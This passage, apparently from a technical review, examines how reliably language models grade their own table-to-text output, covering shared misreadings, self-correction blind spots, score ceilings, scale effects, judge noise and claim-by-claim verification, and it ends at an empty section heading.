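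How well a model catches its own errors depends heavily on how often it repeats a misreading when grading. Suppose a model misreads 10% of tables when writing and 10% when grading, and each table can be misread in only one way. If it writes one sentence about each of 1,000 tables, 100 sentences are false.

| Tables misread both times | False sentences passed | False sentences caught | True sentences rejected |
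|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (pure chance) | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The judge reads 90% of the tables correctly in all three cases, so its accuracy on other writers' sentences can't show how many of its own errors it would catch. In the last case it passes every sentence, so a prompt that halved the number of false sentences wouldn't change the average score.

When a model makes the same misreading as writer and as judge, it can also seem to favour its own output, because it passes its own errors more often than other models' errors. This may partly explain why, in Pombal and colleagues' results on code, GPT-5 was far more likely to pass its own failures than those of unrelated models.

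Memory is another possible source of shared errors. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed facts in database tables to test whether models would follow the tables or their prior knowledge. The changes lowered accuracy more on questions that combined tables or involved time than on simple lookups. Stronger models were more accurate but still didn't always follow the data. A model that writes a remembered date instead of the one in the table may well approve the same date when it grades its output.

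### Is checking easier than writing?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* point out that people often find it easier to tell a good solution from a bad one than to come up with a solution. If the same were true of models, a model could be better at judging text than at writing it.

A model can plausibly see its errors in facts that come from a single cell. When checking "Lind has 20 starts", the judge knows from the sentence which row and column to look at, whereas the writer had to choose a fact from the whole table.

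The advantage mostly disappears for other kinds of statement. To confirm that Lind has the most wins, the judge has to compare every row, just as the writer did. Checking a total means doing the addition again, and checking "No driver won more than five races" also means reading every row. If a description leaves out something important, nothing in the text shows the omission, so the judge has to work out what the description should have contained.

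Comparing a model's accuracy at checking answers with its accuracy at producing them can be misleading. *LakeHopper* (2026) asked ChatGPT to label table columns and, separately, to say whether a given label was right. ChatGPT was roughly twice as accurate at checking. But a random yes or no is right half the time, far more often than a random choice from a long list of labels. If most of the given labels were correct, a model could also score well by always saying yes.

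Something similar may explain a result in *AraTable* (2025), which tested models on Arabic tables. On Wikipedia tables, DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% of direct lookup questions and 59% of reasoning questions correctly, and got 82% of its fact-checking verdicts right. If half the claims were true, correcting the 82% for lucky guesses would lower it to about 63%, only slightly above the reasoning score.

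### Models reviewing their own answers

Most experiments on whether models can find their own mistakes use maths or general knowledge questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the model from changing answers that were already right.

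These models reported errors that weren't there, while Llama 3 gave full marks to a biography with many real ones. Both can happen when a model can't tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Asking it to look for problems may make it more likely to report some, and asking it for a mark may make it more likely to give a high one.

Jiang and colleagues' own experiment is closer to self-grading. They had each model write several answers to the same question and then choose the best. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. Llama 3 70B's accuracy on school maths problems, for example, went from 77.7% to 78.8%. Scoring each answer separately, as G-Eval does, made little difference.

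This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampling settings favoured high-probability answers. When all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, even a perfect judge can't do better than picking one at random.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes between errors a model misses because it can't recognise them and errors it could recognise but doesn't. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer.

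blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge in *FreshTab*, had blind spots of 46%, 69% and 32% on three sets of problems.

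This blind spot probably matters little for G-Eval, because the model receives the text it grades in the same way it would receive an error in the user's message.

Tsui also tested models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, whereas the errors in the main experiment came from other sources. When the models' own errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a model's text into a fresh prompt may therefore not help much if the model lacks the knowledge to spot the error. These errors were in maths and general facts, so the rate for misread tables could be quite different.

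### What has changed with newer models

Self-review no longer generally makes answers worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with five newer models. The biggest gains came on logic puzzles where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

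The gains were smaller on very hard multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right but 9.3% from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely changed. Across the 23 or so types of task in one benchmark, the models improved more where answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. Language models rated how verifiable each type was, so the figure is approximate. This suggests that self-review should help more with checking a fact from a single table cell than with judging which facts matter, but Stav and colleagues did not test summaries or other open-ended writing.

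Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, also have a much smaller blind spot. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on such reasoning had blind spots of 11%, −3% and −5% on Tsui's three sets of problems. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, since ordinary training examples rarely show a model correcting itself.

This should improve the models' writing, but not necessarily their ability to judge it. A reasoning model may already have checked its sentence before finishing it. If so, the remaining errors are ones it missed, and it may well miss them again on a second check.

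### How well models check claims against tables

A judge can fail to match a text to its table even when it didn't write the text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner and colleagues found cases where the judge misread the data, for example by reporting that wind speed measurements were missing when the data included them.

How the judge reaches its verdict makes a large difference. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) tested several models on four collections of claims about tables. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-32B before any tuning of the instructions:

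| Claims | Immediate verdict | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 84.4% | 88.3% |
| Wikipedia tables (TabFact, complex claims) | 64.1% | 84.5% |
| Scientific tables (MMSci) | 68.2% | 86.5% |
| Scientific tables (SciTab) | 52.9% | 66.4% |

TabFact claims are either true or false, so 64.1% isn't far above guessing. A G-Eval prompt that asks for a number straight away is closer to the setup in the first column than the second, which makes Iravani and Conrad's explanation plausible for complex statements. Qwen3-32B scored 86.4% on TabFact when it could query the table with database commands, only slightly better than when it reasoned in words.

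Reasoning can also make a model worse at marking errors. When Kasner and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to think step by step, it marked 0.8 errors per text instead of 2.4 and agreed less with human annotations. It tended to find reasons not to mark real errors.

Stronger models are much better at checking simple claims, but some still miss errors that involve several cells. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, compared ordinary false claims, such as those with a changed number, with claims whose most prominent part is correct. An example from the racing table would be "With five wins from 20 starts, Lind has the best win rate." The two numbers are right, but Lind won 25% of the time and Moreau 29%. The results for scientific tables were:

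| Judge | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a correct main part rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 89.0% | 74.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude look more careful, but they also rejected a quarter of the true claims. When the researchers told Gemini to be stricter, its results moved closer to Claude's, and it rejected more claims, both true and false. The researchers concluded that the models differ mainly in how much support they require before accepting a claim. Giving the judges the relevant facts separately didn't consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together did. The judges' difficulty therefore seems to be in combining the facts rather than finding them.

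Large tables are also still a problem. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), which used very large tables of OECD statistics, the best system was only 36% accurate even when it had the right table.

### Checking one's own statements about a table

Those tests don't show whether a model repeats its own misreadings. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It had four models write statements with words for quantities, and checked the statements with model-written Python code. People then judged the statements from 30 tables per model. For the three strongest models, the code's verdicts matched people's 91.5% to 97.5% of the time.

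For the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, people accepted 56.33% of the statements, the code accepted 46.67%, and the two agreed on 79.67%. If there were 300 statements, which fits all three figures, the code passed 16 of the 131 false statements and rejected 45 of the 169 true ones. Most of the false statements failed the check, which suggests that even a weak model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. However, code that crashes or contains a bug may reject false statements for the wrong reason.

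Narrow questions also seem to help when a model checks its own work. *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (C, Harne and Agarwal, 2025) studied the reverse task, in which Llama 3 70B filled in tables from written reports. Asking the model to review a whole table was often useless or harmful. Asking it to recheck one cell at a time lowered the error rate on the hardest columns of a football dataset from 84.8% to 63.3%, and a second round lowered it to 60.0%. The model could find some of its own errors when asked about a particular value, but most cells in those columns were still wrong. Giving a whole biography a single mark for consistency is more like reviewing the whole table.

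### Contradictions and padding

Under Kasner and Dušek's labels, a misread column usually produces an incorrect claim, while padding is usually not checkable. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of texts with their hallucinations marked, similarly distinguishes conflicts with the source from "baseless" information.

Under the closed-world assumption, the judge accepts a statement only if the table supports it, so it rejects padding. Under the open-world assumption, it accepts anything the table doesn't contradict, including padding. A consistency score should use the closed-world assumption, but a judge that only searches for conflicts is using the open-world one.

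Most of the evidence suggests that prompted judges miss unsupported additions more often than contradictions. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested models on legal claims and found that they accepted 15.4% of claims that were absent from the source and 4.3% of claims that contradicted it. The acceptance rate for unsupported claims varies widely between models. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Mistral accepted 179 scientific claims that lacked enough evidence, while Qwen3 accepted 35 of the same claims.

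Results on structured data are similar. In Kasner and Dušek's study, GPT-4 marked fewer claims as uncheckable than people did. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding a sentence to a text barely lowered the faithfulness scores that GPT-3.5 gave it.

One reason a model may miss a fact it added is that the fact is true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that four large models had missed in news summaries. For every model, the most common kind was a correct fact that the article didn't contain, such as the name of an asteroid. When people replaced these facts with similar but false ones, the judge caught 88.1% of them. The judge was apparently comparing the summary with facts from its training. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025)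 reports the same pattern in GPT-4o, although it examined only 30 errors.

Specialised detectors don't always show this pattern. The one in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) found 76% of obvious baseless information in answers and summaries but only 16% of obvious conflicts. The detector in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) also did better on baseless information in those tasks, but it did better on conflicts in text written from data. Neither detector is a model prompted for a score, so these results are weak evidence about Llama 3. But they show that results from news summaries may not carry over to tables.

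For a musician like Dahlquist, memory could explain why a judge accepts a true statement that isn't in the infobox. It can't explain the marks for David, whom the model could hardly have identified, and his profile is too simple to misread easily. Most likely, Llama 3 accepted the claim of a successful career because nothing in the table conflicted with it. Changing his occupation in the biography to "lawyer" and asking for a new consistency mark would test this. If the mark dropped, it would mean that Llama 3 could connect the text with the table but was only looking for contradictions.

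## How small a difference in quality can a score detect?

A score can show an improvement only if it has room to rise and the rise is larger than the measurement noise. Most of the scores Llama 3 gave its own WikiBio biographies were too close to the maximum to rise much. Some of its MaRDI scores had room to rise, so the size of the noise matters for those.

### No room above 4.996

Llama 3's zero-shot biographies on WikiBio averaged 4.996 out of 5 for relevance. On a whole-number scale, any text scoring below 5 loses at least one mark, so at most 0.4% of the texts scored below 5. A better prompt that removed every fault Llama 3 found would have raised the average by only 0.004. This bunching at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect.

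The same arithmetic gives very different amounts of room for other scores that Llama 3 gave its own zero-shot texts:

| Score | Average | Texts below the top mark | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio, relevance | 4.996 | 0.1–0.4% | 0.004 |
| WikiBio, fluency (of 3) | 2.926 | 3.7–7.4% | 0.074 |
| MaRDI, relevance | 4.827 | 4–17% | 0.173 |
| MaRDI, consistency | 4.436 | 14–56% | 0.564 |

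All of these scores could have fallen a long way, so a judge that already gives the maximum score can still detect that a new prompt is worse, but not that it is better.

The average score alone doesn't show whether the texts are excellent or the judge is lenient. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested this with translations and summaries. The judges' scores bunched together on reference texts, which ought to be nearly perfect. Some of the same judges also graded real system outputs, and all of them gave lower and more varied scores, so the bunching came mostly from the texts. The same could be true of WikiBio, but that can't explain why David's padded biography got full marks.

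Scores bunched at the top can still show differences between systems if enough texts miss the top mark. *ConVAWG* (2026) generates artificial conversations about violence against women and girls, and its four judges gave 5 out of 5 in 57.5% of their 171,155 ratings. Yet on human-likeness, one system got a 5 for 50.7% of its conversations, another for 41.4% and a third for 27.1%. With 99.6% of the texts on the top mark, scores cannot show differences like these.

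### Some judges crowd the top more than others

In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The two Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10, especially the larger model's, while the two GPT-OSS judges' scores covered most of the scale. All four judged the same solutions, and more than half of the model-written ones were wrong, so the quality of the solutions can't explain the clustering.

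Despite the crowding, the larger Qwen3 judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one in 69.5% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with 69.0% and 71.4% for the GPT-OSS judges. One likely reason is that Son and colleagues averaged 64 marks per solution, so two solutions with marks near the top of the scale could still have different averages, such as 9.7 and 9.9. But the larger Qwen3 judge's top-ranked solution was correct less often, 62.6% of the time compared with 67.2% and 72.1% for the other two.

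### What happens when the scale stops at 7.2

The numbers on the scale also affect the scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers to questions in maths, science, programming and chat. They changed only the scale in the prompt and kept the answers the same.

On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of its answers a 5. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it rarely gave the top score and gave 58.5% of them exactly 7.0. When both scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, its most common score drops from 100 to 80, apparently because the model tends to choose round numbers.

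Ordinary scales also produce different averages. On chat questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard, the average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4 when the original scale ran from 0 to 5 and 93.3 when it ran from 0 to 10. That difference equals 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 5, more than ten times the gap between any two of Llama 3's relevance averages on WikiBio. Scores from different scales shouldn't be compared, even after conversion.

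Comparisons within one scale were much more reliable. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade eight models on two benchmarks with six scales, and the ranking never changed. However, when scores on the 0–5 scale were converted to a 100-point range, neighbouring models were at least 1.8 points apart, and the scores for two prompts given to the same model can be much closer than that.

Telling the judge when to give the top mark helped most where answers were clearly right or wrong. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, it cut the share of maths scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

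A finer scale seems to help a little. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten LLM judges' ratings of the sentiment and toxicity of sentences with human ratings. After conversion to a 1–7 scale, the average error was 0.44 points on the two finer scales (0–1 with decimals and 0–100) and 0.55 on the two coarser ones. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale.

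Adding steps to a scale can help even if using larger numbers doesn't. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that their judges matched 12 human raters best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. This seems to conflict with the benefit of more steps, but they allowed fractions on every scale, so they were testing the range of the numbers and not the size of the steps. Neither change helps much if the judge's scores stay near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave even the worse answers average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

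### Splitting 350,000 judgements

Scores that have room to vary can still be noisy. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this noise using 350,000 judgements of chat assistants. The study covered 14 models with three prompt configurations each, counted as 42 separate systems. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand chose for its ability to separate systems. Nine judges scored each answer from 0 to 5.

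Each judge scored everything three times to show how much its scores varied between runs. At first the scores showed no variation because the service was returning saved copies of the earlier responses.

Scores vary because some systems are better, some questions are easier and some judges are harsher. If two systems answer the same questions and face the same judges, easy questions and harsh judges affect both equally and cancel out of the difference. Four kinds of variation don't cancel:

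- System and question: a system happens to do well on these particular questions.
- System and judge: a judge likes a system more, or less, than other judges do.
- All three: a judge likes a system's answers to particular questions.
- Run to run: the same judge gives the same answer a different mark.

Anand combines them as follows:

noise = (system and question ÷ questions) + (system and judge ÷ judges) + (all three ÷ (questions × judges)) + (run to run ÷ (questions × judges × runs))

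minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × noise)

Each term in the first line is a variance, the average squared size of that kind of variation, divided by the number of things it is averaged over. The 2 is there because both systems' scores are noisy. The 1.96 is chosen so that the scores of two equally good systems would differ by more than the threshold only 5% of the time. A real difference of exactly this size would cross the threshold only about half the time, so it is not reliably detectable.

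### The term that more tables cannot shrink

More questions reduce every term except the one for system and judge. With one judge and unlimited questions, that term is all that remains:

limit = 1.96 × √(2 × system and judge)

On MT-Bench, the minimum detectable difference with one judge is 0.63 points for 30 questions and 0.54 for the full 80. With unlimited questions it would be about 0.47, based on the variances Anand published. With two judges and only 30 questions, it would be almost as low, at just under 0.5.

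In table-to-text generation, each question is a table. If Llama 3 scores its own style higher than other judges do, it will do so across all the tables, so averaging a thousand scores won't remove the bias. The same is true if a judge favors long texts or any other habit of one system. In Anand's data, self-preference made up only 0.8% to 4.8% of the system-and-judge term, so most of the term came from other preferences.

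This also means the usual margin of error is too small. Researchers often estimate it by repeatedly resampling the questions and measuring how much the average changes. That method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the full calculation with 30 questions and one judge gave 0.58 to 1.24.

### Nine judges, or the six worth hiring

Anand also calculates a reliability, the share of the variation in systems' average scores that reflects consistent differences between the systems. A common standard is 0.8. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can't exceed

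system ÷ (system + system and judge)

Of the nine judges, one was deliberately weak, one was out of date, and one was a copy of another judge running on a different service. The table shows the results with and without these three, which nobody would choose in practice.

| Questions | Minimum detectable difference (30 questions, nine judges studied) | Reliability limit, nine judges | Reliability limit, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.8, from the six |
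|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.63 | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.58 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.71 | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 1.24 | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

(The numbers of judges needed assume 30 questions and three runs.)

With the six current judges, the limit is above 0.8 on three of the four sets. On the fourth, MT-Bench, it stays just below 0.8, so no number of questions would be enough for a single judge. Llama 3 70B is itself old by now, and the six-judge figures may make it look better than it is.

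The minimum detectable difference ranges from 0.41 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on Anand's own set, given the number of questions each benchmark normally uses. Published papers often report smaller improvements. Anand converted 60 reported improvements to the same scale and found a median of 0.28 points. All 17 from MT-Bench were below that benchmark's minimum.

A lower minimum detectable difference doesn't always mean a better test. A judge that gave every text a 5 would have a minimum of zero but detect no differences. Anand's own set has the highest minimum partly because its systems' averages span 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench, so there are larger differences to detect.

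Human judges have the same problem to a greater degree. On the news summaries in SummEval, Anand compared the system-and-judge variation with the real variation between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. But more reliable model scores were not much more accurate. Using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and 10 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised agreement with the experts' ranking only from 0.596 to 0.710 (where 1 is a perfect match).

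### Asking which text is better

Judges disagree much less when they only choose the better of two answers. Anand had four judges compare answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same 24 questions, showing each pair in both orders. The reliability limit rose to 0.986. This estimate is rough because it uses only 11 systems (one had incomplete data and was left out), but the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is still above every limit in the table.

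However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If two prompts were equally good and one prompt's texts always came first, that prompt would appear to win about 54% to 46%. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't work, because the advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

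Even when the judge sees each pair of outputs in both orders, detecting small differences takes many comparisons. The minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and one judge, and 9.8 points with 805 questions. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7 points.

### Are gaps of 0.01 and 0.5 real?

Llama 3's relevance score for its own WikiBio biographies fell by 0.014 from zero-shot to few-shot on Iravani and Conrad's 1-to-5 scale. That is equivalent to 0.0175 on Anand's 0-to-5 scale, less than a twentieth of the lowest minimum detectable difference. Neighbouring systems in Anand's top ten were about 0.01 points apart, and a single judge put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

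Counting lost marks leads to the same conclusion. The decimals in the WikiBio results are consistent with about 500 biographies per prompt. If that is the number, the zero-shot biographies lost two marks for relevance and the few-shot ones lost nine. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 15.

As printed, the consistency scores on MaRDI rise by 0.564, or 0.71 on Anand's scale. This is more than the smallest detectable difference for each of the three public benchmarks at its normal size, but less than the 1.24 needed for Anand's own set.

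The choice of biographies can't explain a rise that large. The decimals in the MaRDI scores fit averages over about 150 biographies per prompt. Even if every faulty biography had scored 1, which would make the zero-shot average least stable, the standard error of that average (the typical error from having only 150 biographies) would be 0.11, a fifth of the rise. But if the consistency and coherence scores are swapped, the real rise is only 0.091, which could easily be chance.

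These comparisons are only a rough guide, because minimums measured on chat benchmarks don't transfer directly to tables. Anand's judges gave one overall mark for answers to open questions, while Llama 3 gave a separate mark for each criterion. Judges may disagree less about whether a birthplace is correct than about whether advice is helpful. The reliability limit also depends on the instructions. It rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same questions when the judges used MT-Bench's own prompt, which has a 1–10 scale and some reference answers.

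Comparing two prompts for one model may also be easier than comparing two unrelated systems, because a constant self-preference cancels out. The choice of prompt can make a real difference. In Anand's data, it accounted for 55.7% of the variation between systems on MT-Bench.

Reliability figures depend on the texts as well as the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for perfect verdicts, even though the judge got 4.7% of the points wrong. In simulations with that error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

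Zhu also points out that scores from one judge with one prompt can't show how much of the variation is the judge's own error. Iravani and Conrad had only Llama 3's scores, so nobody can estimate the system-and-judge term for biographies from their results. Measuring it would take at least one more judge scoring the same texts.

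## Which changes make self-grading more informative?

The most promising change is to check a text claim by claim, running code to verify claims where possible. Calculating finer scores from the judge's probabilities takes almost no extra work but doesn't help every model, and extra judges help less than you would expect from their number. Most of the evidence comes from chat answers, summaries and database questions, so anyone grading table descriptions should also test the judge on their own texts.

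### Finer scores from the same judge

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured how often ordinary scores tie. Each of 5,000 prompts had two answers, one of which GPT-4 preferred, and twelve judges scored the answers one at a time. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the preferred answer the higher score in 50.1% of pairs, the lower score in 7.4% and the same score in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave tied scores in 69% of pairs. A 1–10 scale cut Llama's ties to 27.1% but raised the share of pairs in the wrong order to 11.7%.

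The study then tried three ways of getting a finer score from the same judge:

- Weighted marks: average the possible marks by their probabilities, as G-Eval does.
- Probability of "yes": ask whether the answer is good and use the probability of the word "yes" as the score.
- Probe: train a small classifier on the judge's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the point where it is about to give a mark.

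The table shows how often each method put the better answer first, averaged over ten sets of pairs. Ties between ordinary marks were broken at random.

| Judge | Mark out of 10 | Weighted marks | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | Not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

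The main benefit of weighting is that it breaks ties. It improved two of these judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 worse by 10 points. It didn't bring Llama's scores closer to the ratings that people and GPT-4 gave single answers. The average correlation was 0.60 with weighting and 0.61 without. Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for grading, could not follow the new prompts, but a probe still got a usable score from it.

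Weighted marks add almost no computation for a model that runs locally, because the software already computes the probabilities. Iravani and Conrad could have read these from Llama 3 without any extra runs. A probe takes more work, since it requires access to the activations and a training set of better and worse texts.

When a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, they can be estimated from 20 repeated marks, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, but this is slow. Wu, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEEval* with Claude 3 Sonnet on SummEval. Repeated marking increased G-Eval's running time from 2 hours per criterion to about 45, without improving its average rank correlation with human ratings (0.484, compared with 0.487 without repeated marking).

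### Explanations, graded examples and rubrics

SEEval changes the prompt in a way that takes less computation. For each criterion, the model generates one explanation of what the grading task means and how it relates to the model's existing knowledge. SEEval adds this explanation to the prompt for every text. With one run per summary, the average correlation on SummEval rose from 0.487 for G-Eval to 0.524, and the correlation for consistency rose from 0.571 to 0.643. Fluency fell slightly. With three other models, the average correlation rose by between 0.016 and 0.044, and the running time was about the same as G-Eval's.

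Wu and colleagues tested only summaries and dialogue, and did not check the model's explanations for misunderstandings. These are a risk with tables because, if the model explains consistency as "nothing contradicts the source", every later prompt will contain a definition that allows padding the table doesn't support.

A judge can also analyse each text before marking it. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 do this on SummEval, its average correlation with human marks rose from 0.400 to 0.515. When the model explained its mark afterwards instead, the correlation was 0.454. Adding five examples with human marks raised the correlation from 0.400 to 0.456 when the model gave only a mark, but lowered it from 0.515 to 0.487 when the model analysed the text first. A single example lowered it in both cases. Graded examples therefore seem to substitute only partly for analysis, and they make every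 prompt longer.

The evidence on rubrics, which describe what each mark means, seems contradictory. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted errors in good answers and counted how often the judge's score stayed the same. GPT-4 Turbo's score stayed the same for 54% of the planted factual errors without a rubric and 73% with one. They concluded that simpler prompts worked better for grading single answers.

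With the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo changed its score for only 4% of the harmless edits, compared with 29% without it. It also responded to fewer errors, 27% instead of 46%, but the gap between the two rates grew from 17 points to 23. By this measure the rubric made the judge slightly better. The rubric's scale had only three marks, which may explain some of the lost sensitivity to errors, and using five marks helped a little.

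### What a reference text adds

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, found a larger benefit from rubrics and an even larger one from references. They had GPT-5.2 score pairs of texts that trained annotators had also scored, and checked whether it preferred the same text. On the task of writing a whole text from an instruction, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators on 92% of pairs. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference, which is close to guessing. Across the four writing tasks, removing the rubric lowered agreement by an average of 14.5 points, and removing the reference lowered it by 25.5. The percentages suggest that each task had only 50 pairs, so the individual figures are rough.

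A reference should matter less for table-to-text generation than for essays, where the judge has nothing else to compare the text with, because the table already contains the facts. The reference would mostly show which facts to include, and how long and formal the text should be. It can also do harm if the judge rewards facts that are in the reference but not in the table, such as Dahlquist's time in Silkworm.

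References can also make a judge strict without making it good at telling errors from harmless edits. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a correct answer to compare with, it gave full marks to only 1% of answers with a planted factual error, but also to only 13% of answers with harmless edits.

Profiles like MaRDI's have no reference to add. The model could write one, but that reference might contain the same misreadings as the text.

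### One claim at a time

One can split the text into single claims and ask the model which cells support each one, instead of asking for a mark for the whole text. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, does this with two prompts. With the first, the model splits a claim into parts that can be checked against the table. With the second, it links each part to a row, a column and a cell value, or writes out a calculation.

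Take the table of racing drivers and the sentence "Lind, a crowd favourite with 20 starts, has the most wins."

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lind has 20 starts | Row Lind, column Starts: 20 | Supported |
| Lind has the most wins | Column Wins: 3, 5, 4 | Supported |
| Lind is a crowd favourite | No cell | Not supported |

The last row needs care because *SciLens* lets "background" claims, such as motivations and interpretations, pass unless the table contradicts them. That is sensible for a scientific paper but wrong for a biography, where David's "successful career" would pass as background. A grading prompt for table-to-text output should tell the model to reject any claim that no cell supports.

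This approach takes several model calls per text, and the model may still misread a cell. Code can look up the values instead. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, a model wrote Python checks for its own statements after seeing the column names but not the cell values. It could not misread a cell because Python did the lookup, but it could still choose the wrong column.

Based on the published percentages and error counts, the code passed only 7 of the 215 false statements that the three strongest models had made and rejected 82 of their 1,585 true ones. This is the best evidence that a model can check its own table-based text, though the tables were tidy and had only 15 rows each.

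The wrong rejections often came from faulty logic. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and others rejected "X or Y" when only one of the two was true. The procedure also failed completely on 5 to 22 of the 100 tables, depending on the model.

Matching numbers alone is easier to program but catches fewer errors. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from databases and flags any number in the answer that matches no returned cell or row count. This check would catch an invented number but miss "Costa has the most wins, with nine", because nine is in the table, under podiums. Venkat and Anjali point out that models rarely invent the number and more often choose the wrong column.

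Asking the model the same question several times catches some of these mistakes. On the benchmark Spider, the system's original score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 56.6% of the time. Scoring the answer by its agreement with four other attempts did so 74.9% of the time. Averaging that agreement with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right raised the figure to 83.7%, though the gain was smaller under a stricter definition of a right answer. Five attempts take about five times as much computation as one, and they don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

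### A separate check for omissions

Checking each claim doesn't show what the output leaves out. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* measured coverage separately, as the share of rows and the share of columns that the statements mention. A model can cover most of a table and still be inaccurate. Llama 3.1 8B covered 95% of the rows and 88% of the columns, but only 49% of its statements passed the code check.

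For a short description, which shouldn't aim to cover every column, it makes more sense to decide in advance which cells matter, such as name, occupation and dates, and check that the text mentions each one. ToTTo's highlighted cells already provide such a list. Without one, somebody has to choose the important fields once for each type of table, which is much less work than writing a reference for every table.

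### Ten judges worth three and a half

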